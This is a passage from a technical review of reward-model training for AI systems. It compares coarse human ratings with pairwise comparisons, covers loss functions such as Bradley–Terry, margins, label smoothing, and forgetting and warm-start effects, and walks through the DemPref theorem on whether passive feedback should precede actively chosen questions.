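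With simulated ratings collected during training, R4 reached a significantly higher final return than White's method and three comparison-based methods in four of six robotics tasks. The budget counted a rating and a comparison as one label each, which favours comparisons because each involves two trajectories. But the simulated rater gave far more detailed ratings than most people could. On one walking task, the rater started with 16 classes and made no errors, so a rating could provide up to four bits of information, while a comparison could provide at most one. R4 also collected more of its labels early in training and used its own method to choose trajectories, although in two of three tasks it did about as well without these additions.

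On a running task, a more accurate ordering of trajectories again did not give a better policy. R4 trained the best policy, although its reward model's rank agreement with the true reward was only 0.60, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for the comparison methods.

In a user study of eight people, seven rated a robot arm and six rated a hopping robot. Each reward model learned from 100 ratings by one person. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and some used a class only once. R4 trained better policies than White's method on both tasks. For the hopping robot, the average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White's method. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they made no pairwise comparisons, so this figure doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing.

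### Learning classes and numbers together

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) add a squared-error term to the cross-entropy loss because, they argue, cross-entropy ignores the order of the grades and treats a 3 as no closer to a 4 than to a 1. That is true when a network has a separate output for each class. In White's method, a single return determines all the probabilities, so the order does affect the loss. This is why the loss in the earlier example was so much higher for calling the clip "bad" than for calling it "fair".

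The squared-error term needs a numerical target for each clip, and Wu and colleagues use

target = ln(1 + α × sum of the class number over all steps)

For a 50-step clip and α = 0.5, the value used in the paper's experiments, classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The logarithm keeps training stable early on, when a random policy produces mostly bad clips. It also makes the gap between the two lowest classes about eight times as large as the gap between the two highest, so this term does little to separate good clips from very good ones.

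The model learns how much weight to give each term:

loss = C/(2λ₁²) + ln λ₁ + S/(2λ₂²) + ln λ₂

C is the cross-entropy and S is the squared error. A large λ reduces the weight of its term, and the logarithm penalises large values so that the model can't ignore both terms. For a given C, the best λ₁² equals C, and likewise for S. Each term is therefore weighted in inverse proportion to its current size, so the task the model is doing better on gets more weight.

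Wu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks with two to six classes, using 2,000 simulated ratings for each setting. It consistently beat White's method. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. A learned reward can be easier to optimise than the true one, so this result doesn't mean the reward model was especially accurate. In a few settings, equal fixed weights or the squared error alone did slightly better than learned weights. Because the ratings were simulated, it remains open whether the method works when human raters are inconsistent.

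### Turning ratings into pairs

A developer can also use only the order of the grades. The higher-graded of two responses to the same prompt counts as the winner, and the reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, as if someone had compared them directly.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used this conversion to train a reward model for statements that people with different opinions could accept. Each participant rated their agreement with six statements about a question on a seven-point scale, giving 15 possible pairs. Both ratings in a pair come from the same person, so it doesn't matter how strict that person is. But the pairs overlap heavily, because each statement can appear in five of them. The reward model began to overfit before it had seen every pair once.

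The conversion discards ties because the Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser. When Wang and colleagues converted the *HelpSteer2* grades to train a policy directly on pairs, they lost nearly three in ten pairs this way. Treating a tie as a 50–50 result would keep those pairs, but it would train the model to score the two responses equally, even though responses with the same grade can differ in quality. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) studies a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a tie as a third possible outcome. It finds that if people can't report ties and choose at random instead, the reward model misjudges how strongly they prefer one response to another. That version suits ties reported by people who looked at both responses, which are stronger evidence of equality than two separate ratings of 3.

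Bakker and colleagues also dropped every pair whose ratings differed by only one point. The reward model then trained faster and did better, even on test pairs that included one-point differences, probably because small differences in ratings are noisy. Participants rated every statement twice, and a third of those who supplied training data were so inconsistent that the researchers discarded all their ratings. Even a more careful person may give a 5 one time and a 6 the next. Once a developer converts the ratings to comparisons, the loss treats one-point and six-point differences as equally decisive, so these unreliable pairs have as much influence as the clear ones.

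Converting grades into pairwise comparisons adds no information for a model that has already learned from those grades, so a refinement phase needs new judgments. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues continued training their regression model on pairs derived from the same data, and its score went from 93.0 to 92.9 per cent.

### Five items, three with the same grade

Suppose people grade five responses to one prompt from 0 to 4, and each grade is the true value rounded to the nearest whole number. A regression model then learns the scores in the last column.

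| Response | True value | Grade | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 2.6 | 3 | 3.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 3 | 2.9 |
| D | 3.4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| E | 3.9 | 4 | 3.9 |

The model correctly rates A as poor, E as excellent, and the others as good. A score near 3 means the same for any prompt, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed score. Bradley–Terry scores don't allow this. The best Bradley–Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

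The reward model orders all seven pairs with different grades correctly, but it orders two of the three pairs among B, C and D incorrectly. If the policy produced only A, B, C and D, best-of-N sampling would choose B, the worst of the three good responses. More training on the same grades wouldn't reliably fix this, because changing the scores of B, C and D to 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, which is the correct order, would leave the squared error unchanged.

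The other losses have the same gap. White's method would pull the scores of B, C and D together, and R4 would never rank the three against one another, because it draws only one item from each class. Converting the ratings into pairs would discard all three ties. If the developer also dropped one-point differences, only the four pairs that include A would remain, and the model would learn nothing about the order of the other four responses. Bakker's rule suits a seven-point scale better than a five-point one.

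Items with the same grade often differ in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), people rated sensations on the skin and then compared those whose ratings differed by less than two points. The comparisons revealed an order among sensations with equal ratings and mostly preserved the rough order from the ratings.

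However, a trained model doesn't necessarily rank responses within a grade at random. A response near the top of the range for a 3 will sometimes get a 4, so responses like it have a slightly higher average grade, and a model with enough data can learn the difference. This may help explain why the 340-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on grades alone scored 87.1 per cent on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, 6.5 points above the next best model. Most of those questions compare a good answer with an excellent one. But several careful annotators graded each response in the training data, and a single quick rating provides much less of this information.

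White and colleagues listed the missing order within classes as a limitation of their method. For future work, they suggested using ratings for fast initial learning and then refining the reward with comparisons between selected pairs, but they did not test this schedule.

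## How do comparisons refine a model that coarse labels have trained?

People compare the pairs that the rating-trained model scores nearly alike, and the developer then trains the model on their choices. This step should correct how the model ranks those pairs without making its other rankings worse. That is difficult because the model learned to predict ratings and now has to predict choices.

### Three ways to carry the ratings forward

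With a warm start, the second phase uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, so the ratings affect the result only through the starting point. If the loss had a single minimum and training always reached it, the ratings would have no effect. In a neural network, some of their influence usually remains, but the developer can't directly control how much.

A Bayesian prior makes that influence explicit. The ratings give a probability distribution over the model's weights θ, and the comparisons update it:

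P(θ given both) ∝ P(comparisons given θ) × P(θ given ratings)

Suppose the ratings put A ahead of B by 0.1 in Bradley–Terry units, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person then chooses B. The most probable difference becomes −0.02, so the order barely reverses. If the ratings had put A ahead by 2, with the same uncertainty, the choice of B would reduce the lead only to 1.79. A warm start does not keep the model close to the estimates from the ratings, so enough training on that one choice would reverse the second pair too.

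Exact updating is practical when the reward function has only a few weights, as in DemPref, a robotics method whose prior comes from demonstrations. For a large network, a developer can approximate the update by penalizing the weights' distance from the values learned on the ratings.

A joint loss keeps the ratings in training:

loss = comparison loss + λ × rating loss

The constant λ sets how much the ratings count. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* uses a version with two output layers on one network. One layer learns from comparisons and the other learns to predict ratings, so each can have its own scale, and the two sets of labels can cover different responses. With 40,000 comparisons and the human ratings from *HelpSteer2*, the comparison layer of a 2-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 per cent on RewardBench, while a model trained on the comparisons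 alone scored 64.2 per cent. The ratings layer also improved, from 55.8 to 65.4 per cent. These gains show that having both kinds of label helps, but they don't show that training on them together beats training on one after the other.

### Putting grades and preferences on one scale

A model trained on grades produces scores in grade points, but the Bradley–Terry model needs score differences in log-odds. If one response scores 4 and another scores 3, the difference is 1, which gives a predicted probability of σ(1), or 73 per cent, that people will choose the first. If they actually choose it 95 per cent of the time, the difference should be ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so training on comparisons has to stretch the scores about 2.9 times.

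Without a correction to the scale, training stretches the gap between two responses' scores even when their order is already right, and this changes weights used to score the whole pool. Close pairs provide little evidence about the right scale. A difference of 0.1 implies a 52 per cent preference before stretching and 57 per cent after, and it takes many comparisons to tell these apart. A developer could include some distant pairs to estimate the scale, even though their order isn't in doubt.

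The simplest correction is a learned factor β that multiplies every difference:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used such a factor in ArmoRM, the reward model they introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They first trained a layer to predict ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They then froze that layer and used comparisons to train a small network that weights the attributes for each prompt. They started the factor, β, at 100, where a score difference of only 0.03 implies a 95 per cent probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

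Because of the freezing, the model couldn't lose what it had learned from the ratings when it trained on comparisons, but it also couldn't learn about qualities that the attributes miss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its underlying network. That network had already been trained on comparisons, and ArmoRM used many other datasets, so the result isn't a clean test of ratings followed by comparisons.

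Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, trained a model that scores computer-generated music on both kinds of label. For comparisons, they put the raw score s into the Bradley–Terry loss. For ratings from 1 to 5, they first convert it:

predicted rating = 2 tanh(as + b) + 3

They then train on the squared error between the predicted and actual rating. Because tanh runs from −1 to 1, the prediction stays between 1 and 5. The scale a starts at 0.2 and the offset b at 0, so a score of 0 corresponds to a rating of 3, and a score of 2.75 to a rating of 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that 2.75-point difference means a 94 per cent preference for the higher-scoring piece, close to the hypothetical 95 per cent above. The curve flattens towards the ends, so two excellent pieces can have well-separated scores even when both have predicted ratings near 5.

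The exact conversion seems to matter little. Ma and colleagues also tried a straight line, ordinal regression and no conversion, and accuracy on human comparisons stayed between 74.4 and 75.8 per cent. The correlation with a separate set of human ratings varied more, from 0.46 with the straight line to 0.61 with ordinal regression.

The first phase can also leave the gaps between scores too large. Ma and colleagues trained a model first on about 110,000 comparisons labelled by a language model, then on 6,647 human labels, a mixture of comparisons and ratings. Their first phase used comparisons rather than ratings, but the problem of moving to the second phase is similar. After the first phase, the model was so overconfident that its loss on human comparisons could exceed 1.2, whereas guessing 50–50 gives 0.69. After training on human comparisons, it judged musical quality correctly 75.2 per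 cent of the time, barely better than the 75.0 per cent of a model that had skipped the first phase.

Ma and colleagues fixed this with label smoothing, which trains the model in the first phase to give the winner a 90 per cent chance of winning instead of 100 per cent. Training then no longer pushes scores more than ln 9 (about 2.2) apart. Final accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent. The coarse labels contained useful information, but the model could use it only after label smoothing corrected its overconfidence.

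### Using the strength of a preference

People who compare two responses can often report how much better the winner is. If both responses have ratings, the difference in grades is a rough substitute. A developer can put this strength, m, inside the logistic function as a margin or outside it as a weight:

margin loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

weighted loss = −m ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

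Suppose the preference strength is 3 and the winner's score is already 3 above the loser's. The plain Bradley–Terry loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of only 0.047. Using the strength as a weight triples the gradient to 0.14. Using it as a margin raises the gradient to 0.50, because the loss now treats a lead of 3 as a tie. A margin sets how far apart the scores should be, so the developer has to express it in the same units as the scores, whereas a weight only sets how much a pair counts.

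In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a margin raised the average RewardBench score from 64.2 to 66.1 per cent with 40,000 comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 14 points, but accuracy on safety fell by 9. Weights have a further drawback in a refinement phase if the developer mixes old and new comparisons. Most preferences between close items are weak, so the weighted loss gives the least influence to the pairs that the phase is meant to correct.

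Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead treat each label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response. A clear win has the label z = 1, "slightly better" might be 0.75, and a tie is 0.5. The loss is

loss = −z ln σ(d) − (1 − z) ln σ(−d)

where d is the first response's score minus the second's. With z = 1, the loss keeps falling as d grows. With z = 0.75 it is lowest at d = ln 3, about 1.1, and with a tie it is lowest at 0. This suits a refinement phase, because a slight preference can correct the order of two close items without pushing them far apart.

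The method assumes that the labels are right on average, so if 80 per cent of people would prefer the first response, the average label must be 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would agree. They prove that if the labels are right on average, finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on the error on new data, though the actual error need not fall.

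In the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.7 per cent on RewardBench when trained on plain choices, 80.2 per cent with three levels of preference, and 81.0 per cent with five. The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by construction, so the gain might be smaller with people who use "slightly better" loosely.

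Another of their experiments varied the share of ties. With a 2-billion-parameter model, replacing a quarter of the clear choices with ties raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent, but the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can minimise the loss on ties by giving every response the same score. A refinement phase that selects only very close pairs could push a model towards equal scores if people call most of those pairs ties.

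### What the refinement phase can undo

Bradley–Terry training does nothing to preserve the absolute meaning that the ratings gave to the scores. Because the same network scores all the responses, the overall level of the scores can drift during the refinement phase, and by different amounts for different prompts. A developer who relies on a fixed cut-off can refit a scale and an offset to some ratings afterwards, which corrects uniform drift but not drift that varies between prompts.

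The model may also forget part of the order it learned from the ratings. That would be especially harmful if it had learned mostly from the ratings, which is plausible. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many base models on either the ratings or the comparisons of the *HelpSteer2* responses, and the models trained on ratings did much better.

Direct evidence on forgetting comes from training policies. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained language models on comparisons about harmlessness and then on comparisons about helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy without a separate reward model. The average margin by which the policy favoured the more harmless response fell by 24 per cent in the second phase. When the order was reversed, the margin for helpfulness fell by 69 per cent. Accuracy on the first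 goal stayed above chance, at 61 per cent for harmlessness and 55 per cent for helpfulness. A reward model would probably forget less, because ratings and comparisons that measure the same quality should conflict less than harmlessness and helpfulness do.

Forgetting can occur even when the two phases agree. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied policies trained on comparisons and on written answers, one after the other. They prove that for some datasets the result stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two goals, however long each phase lasts. In their small illustration, some weights do well on both goals, but sequential training misses them because each phase minimizes only its own loss.

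Their remedy is to choose randomly between the two losses before each training step, with fixed odds. On average, this minimises the weighted sum of both losses, and it takes little more computation than sequential training. In a refinement phase, this would mean replaying old ratings. If one step in five used them, the model would keep training on the distinction between a 1 and a 4 while it learned to order the 3s. Replay would also limit the drift in the scores' absolute level.

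### Does a warm start make a network learn worse?

A network can also retain what it learned in the first phase and still learn less well from the second. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared an image classifier trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it with one trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but with a common training algorithm the warm-started classifier labelled 74.4 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the other. Even a few passes through the first half were enough to reduce accuracy on new images. Logistic regression, whose loss has no misleading local minima, was hardly affected.

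Coarse labels could make this worse because they are noisy. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) trained image classifiers on wrong labels in the first phase and correct ones in the second. The more labels were wrong in the first phase, the less accurate the final classifiers were on new images.

Ash and Adams found a simple fix called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before the second phase. With a factor of 0.6, the classifier did as well as one trained from scratch and trained much faster. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) later found that the method could beat training from scratch. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), raising the learning rate again at the start of the second phase also closes the gap with training from scratch, but the full benefit requires keeping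 the weights from growing in the first phase.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that large language models also gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new material as well as a fresh network does, and that greater size only delays the loss. In *FIRE* (2026), language models learned less well after a longer first phase, but resetting them completely to random weights was no better, because it also erased what they had learned.

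For most two-phase schedules, a warm start is still a reasonable choice. Ash and Adams found that it often helps when the second dataset is small, and comparisons are usually scarcer than ratings. In *CMI-RewardBench*, the full model, which was first trained on model-written labels, reached 76.1 per cent on human comparisons, against 72.2 per cent for a model trained only on the human labels. A developer with plenty of comparisons has more reason to try starting again from the pretrained language model and training on ratings and comparisons together.

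A small learning rate keeps the weights close to those learned from ratings, which helps preserve the rough order, while a larger one makes it easier to leave a poor starting point. With a few hundred comparisons, forgetting and overfitting are probably the greater dangers, so a small rate and early stopping make sense. Ma and colleagues stopped their second phase after 250 steps, less than two passes through the human labels, and chose that point by checking held-out data. A developer worried about forgetting should hold out ratings as well as comparisons.

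### The case for training on everything at once

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) argue against sequential training. They study demonstrations followed by comparisons, and concede that this sequence works well in practice. But they object that the model may forget, or never use, information that only the demonstrations contain.

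Their alternative, LEOPARD, turns every kind of feedback into an ordering. A comparison puts one trajectory above another, and a good demonstration goes above everything the agent has done so far. For each trajectory x that ranks above others, the model computes

P(x) = e^R(x) / (e^R(x) + sum of e^R(y) for every y ranked below x)

where R is the predicted return. This version leaves out a constant for the reliability of the feedback. If a demonstration has a return of 3 and the agent's two attempts have returns of 1 and 0, the probability is 0.84 and the loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. With only one trajectory below x, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. LEOPARD adds up the losses for all the feedback and refits the reward model in each of eight rounds, between which the policy trains, so the demonstrations never drop out.

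Brown and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with simulated feedback. Their sequential baseline learned a reward from demonstrations with an older method, DeepIRL, and then refined it with comparisons. The table gives the average true reward of the final policies, using the best of several training settings for each baseline. Methods that used both kinds of feedback got half as many demonstrations as the demonstrations-only runs.

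| Task | LEOPARD, both | DeepIRL, then comparisons | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | DeepIRL, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 5,650 | 1,540 | 5,020 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | 580 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −34 | −159 |
| Ant (walking) | 2,630 | −766 | 3,000 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD beat the sequence by a wide margin on every task, but joint training doesn't explain all of that margin. On Half Cheetah, LEOPARD was already far ahead with demonstrations alone, so much of its advantage there comes from learning better from demonstrations. It also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines couldn't use. AILP, another method that combines demonstrations and comparisons, beat the sequence on Lunar Lander and Ant but lost to it on the other two tasks.

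The sequential results are still a reason for caution, because DeepIRL followed by comparisons did far worse than DeepIRL with demonstrations alone on three of the four tasks. Forgetting would explain this, but so might the smaller number of demonstrations or a mismatch of scale when training switched to comparisons. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

What a reward model learns from ratings should be easier to preserve than what it learns from demonstrations. An expert's demonstration usually looks nothing like the agent's early attempts, so comparisons between those attempts do little to reinforce what the model learned from it. Ratings and comparisons can cover the same items, but a refinement phase compares only close pairs, so it doesn't retrain the model on the difference between poor and excellent items. Brown and colleagues propose including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings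 in their method by ranking every approved trajectory above every rejected one, but they haven't tested this.

Their objection applies to training in sequence, not to collecting labels in sequence. A developer can collect ratings first, use a model trained on them to choose which pairs people compare, and then train the final reward model on both sets of labels together.

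## Should the coarse labels come first?

The main reason to collect ratings first is that they can help choose which pairs people compare. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem about this advantage in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, although their coarse source is demonstrations, not ratings. In the method they study, DemPref, a person first steers a robot through a task and then compares pairs of trajectories that an algorithm has chosen. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

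### From a demonstration to a belief

DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of a few features that the designer has listed:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) holds the features of trajectory ξ, and ω holds their weights. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, the features are its average distance to the target, its height above the table and its distance to an obstacle. With only three weights to learn, the algorithm can maintain a probability distribution over all their possible values. Bıyık and colleagues call this distribution the robot's belief.

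The belief starts out uniform. A demonstration ξD changes it to

b(ω) ∝ exp(β ω · Φ(ξD)) × P(ω)

where P(ω) is the starting distribution. The formula comes from the Boltzmann model of behaviour, in which people are more likely to demonstrate a trajectory the higher its reward. The constant β represents how reliable they are, and at β = 0 a demonstration leaves the belief unchanged. Demonstrations are a coarse source partly because a person who steers a seven-jointed arm from a keyboard makes mistakes. People also don't always want a robot to copy them. Bıyık and colleagues mention research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did themselves.

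Each comparison then updates this belief in the Bayesian way described earlier, using the Bradley–Terry model with R as the score.

### Choosing the next pair

DemPref chooses the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about ω the most. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a pair is

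H(ω) − average H(ω | answer)

By Bayes' rule, P(ω | answer) / P(ω) equals P(answer | ω) / P(answer). The information gain is the average logarithm of the first ratio, so it is also the average logarithm of the second, which works out as

H(answer) − average H(answer | ω)

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The average that the formula subtracts is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the robot knew the exact weights. The best pairs are therefore those where the robot can't predict the answer but the person can choose easily.

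Suppose the robot believes the person is equally likely to care most about speed or about avoiding spills. If the two trajectories are almost identical, either kind of person would choose at random, and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one trajectory is fast and the other careful, someone who cares about speed might choose the fast one 90 per cent of the time, and someone who cares about spills 10 per cent of the time. The robot's uncertainty about the choice is still 1 bit, but the person's is 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

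Palan and colleagues had used an older rule, volume removal, which can't tell these two pairs apart. It multiplies the belief by the probability of the answer, as the normal update does, but doesn't rescale the result to add up to 1. If the robot expects the person to choose the first trajectory with probability p, that choice shrinks the total from 1 to p, and the other choice shrinks it to 1 − p. The rule picks the pair with the largest expected loss:

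p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.5, as it is for both pairs in the example. Since p is also 0.5 for two copies of the same trajectory, an identical pair is among the best choices under this rule. The answer to such a pair halves the probability of every ω, and rescaling restores the old belief exactly. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck before it reaches an identical one.

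Always picking the pair with the smallest gap in predicted score has the same problem. A small gap means the predicted answer is near 50–50, whether the model's scores are uncertain or the items are equally good.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks, and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) tested both rules on people, 15 on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those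 questions.

### When to stop asking

Every question takes a person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain of each pair. The robot stops asking when the result is negative for every pair.

Suppose the robot asks a question only if the answer is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits of information. In the example with the fast and careful trajectories, the first comparison is expected to provide 0.53 bits, so the robot asks. If the person chooses the careful trajectory, the robot's belief that they care most about spills rises to 90 per cent. A second comparison of the same kind is then expected to provide 0.21 bits, so the robot asks again. If the person makes the same choice, the belief rises to 98.8 per cent, and the robot stops because a third comparison would be expected to provide only 0.03 bits. If the second answer contradicts the first, the belief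 returns to 50 per cent and the robot keeps asking.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this rule is optimal. On average, a question provides no more information after other answers than it would now, so if no single question is worth its cost, no fixed list of questions is either. But the robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answers instead of following a fixed list. One unlikely answer can make a later question far more informative, so the rule can stop too early. In simulations on four tasks, the rule still brought the total information minus the total cost close to its maximum.

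### The theorem about order

Bıyık and colleagues call demonstrations passive data, because the algorithm doesn't choose what the person shows, and comparisons active data, because the algorithm uses its current belief to choose each pair. By the theorem, collecting the demonstrations first gives at least as much information about ω as collecting them after the comparisons.

Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answers to questions chosen after them, and q′ the answers to questions chosen without them. I(ω; X) is the information that X gives about ω, and I(ω; X | D) is what X adds for a robot that already has D. The proof has three lines:

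I(ω; D, q*) = I(ω; D) + I(ω; q* | D)

≥ I(ω; D) + I(ω; q′ | D)

= I(ω; q′, D)

The two equalities follow from the chain rule, by which the information from two sources is the information from one plus whatever the other adds. The inequality holds because the algorithm chose the questions behind q* to be as informative as possible given D, but chose the others without using D.

For a single question, the inequality holds because the algorithm could have picked the same question as before, and it picks a different one only if that is more informative. The argument has a gap when there are several questions, because DemPref is greedy. It picks the best next question without planning ahead, and a series of questions picked this way may not be the best series.

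A small invented example shows that the theorem can fail for this reason. A robot must learn whether a person minds noise and whether they mind spills. It can ask for two of three comparisons, which people answer without error. One reveals whether the person minds noise, another whether they mind spills, and the third whether they mind at least one. A demonstration is equally likely to lower the chance of each dislike to one third or raise it to two thirds. In both cases, the two dislikes are independent after the demonstration.

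If the robot asks before the demonstration, a comparison about noise or spills alone is worth 1 bit and the combined one 0.85, so it starts with one of the separate comparisons. Its second question then always settles the other dislike. If the demonstration comes first and lowers both chances to one third, the combined comparison is worth 0.99 bits and the separate ones 0.92, so the greedy robot starts with the combined one. If the person minds at least one of the two, the robot next asks about one of them, say noise. If they do mind noise, the robot has no question left to ask about spills. This happens in one case out of six. Asking before the demonstration would have settled whether the person minds each one every time.

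The theorem does hold if the robot plans the whole series of questions in advance, including what to ask next after every possible answer. The robot could then always ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstration. But finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general, which is why DemPref chooses questions greedily.

Choosing questions greedily may still come close to the best plan. *Asking Easy Questions* gave a guarantee of this, but the 2020 paper no longer does, because information gain has diminishing returns only on average and the guarantee would require them after every possible answer. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that a greedy search is nearly optimal when answers contain no errors. When answers are noisy, they find cases where choosing by information gain takes far more questions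 than necessary, because some questions reveal little separately but a lot together. According to Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, greedy choice works well if the noise leaves the answers distinct enough, but can otherwise fail to pick informative questions. The close pairs in a refinement phase probably fall into this harder case, since people's answers to them are often close to random.

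### What else the proof assumes

The proof also requires a demonstration to be equally informative whenever it arrives. In his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık adds the condition that the demonstrations must depend on the same variables in either order. A person who has already watched 30 robot trajectories may steer better than a beginner, which would violate this condition. The belief update also assumes that answers are independent given ω, which is false if people judge each pair by contrast with the previous one.

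When questions differ in cost, the algorithm maximises information minus cost, so after the demonstration it may choose a less informative, lower-cost question than it would have chosen before. Even for a single question, the argument then shows only that information minus cost is at least as high, not that information alone is.

All the quantities in the proof come from the robot's model of the person, so the calculated information can be misleading if that model is wrong. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this with 500 simulated people, who each taught a robot arm with one demonstration and 10 comparisons. The task depended on three features. When DemPref had only two of them, its performance fell as it received more comparisons, because it treated answers about the missing feature as feedback on the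 other two. A neural network doesn't depend on a fixed list of features, but the bias towards long responses described earlier can mislead it in a similar way.

### How much difference the order makes

Bıyık and colleagues tested both orders on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching with the arm of a Fetch robot. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a person with each one. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons, with the demonstration either first or last. They measured alignment, the average cosine similarity between the true reward weights and weights drawn from the belief, where 1 is perfect.

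Alignment was consistently higher with the demonstration first, but the differences were small, especially for the Fetch arm. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm than giving it later, above all in the first few comparisons. The researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference between the two orders very small. That demonstration was the best trajectory in a large collection, and a person with a keyboard would rarely do as well.

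In an earlier simulation, Palan and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration saves. One demonstration and 10 comparisons gave the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for the Fetch arm. Going from one demonstration to three helped with landing and, early on, with driving. For the Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three were worse than one, though still better than none. They explain that several poor demonstrations concentrate the belief in the wrong place, which comparisons then take longer to correct. A coarse phase can therefore be too long if its errors don't average out.

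They also found a way to make a poor demonstration less harmful. Each question showed the demonstration alongside the new trajectories, and whichever the person liked best took the demonstration's place in the next question. In the landing task, 10 of these questions gave the same alignment as about 20 ordinary ones when the demonstration was poor, and as about 15 when it was good.

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a real Fetch arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two methods. One used only five demonstrations, and the other used one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers had picked these numbers so that both methods learned about equally well in simulation. They trained a policy on each learned reward, and the participants watched the arm perform in a slightly different scene.

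Participants judged that the arm trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). In many cases, the arm trained on demonstrations alone didn't reach for the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer in one of the test scenes. Training took about 30 minutes of a person's time. Participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about the 45 seconds the computer took to produce each new pair. The study supports adding comparisons to a demonstration, but it doesn't test the order, because nobody made the comparisons first.

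### Ratings can be passive or active

The proof relies only on the demonstrations being passive and the comparisons being active, not on the demonstrations being coarse. If a developer had a fixed set of old comparisons and could choose which items people rate, the same argument would put the comparisons first.

Ratings of a fixed batch are passive, like the grades for all 1,000 responses in the hypothetical schedule described earlier. They can take the place of the demonstrations in the belief:

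b(ω) ∝ P(ω) × P(rating 1 | ω) × P(rating 2 | ω) × …

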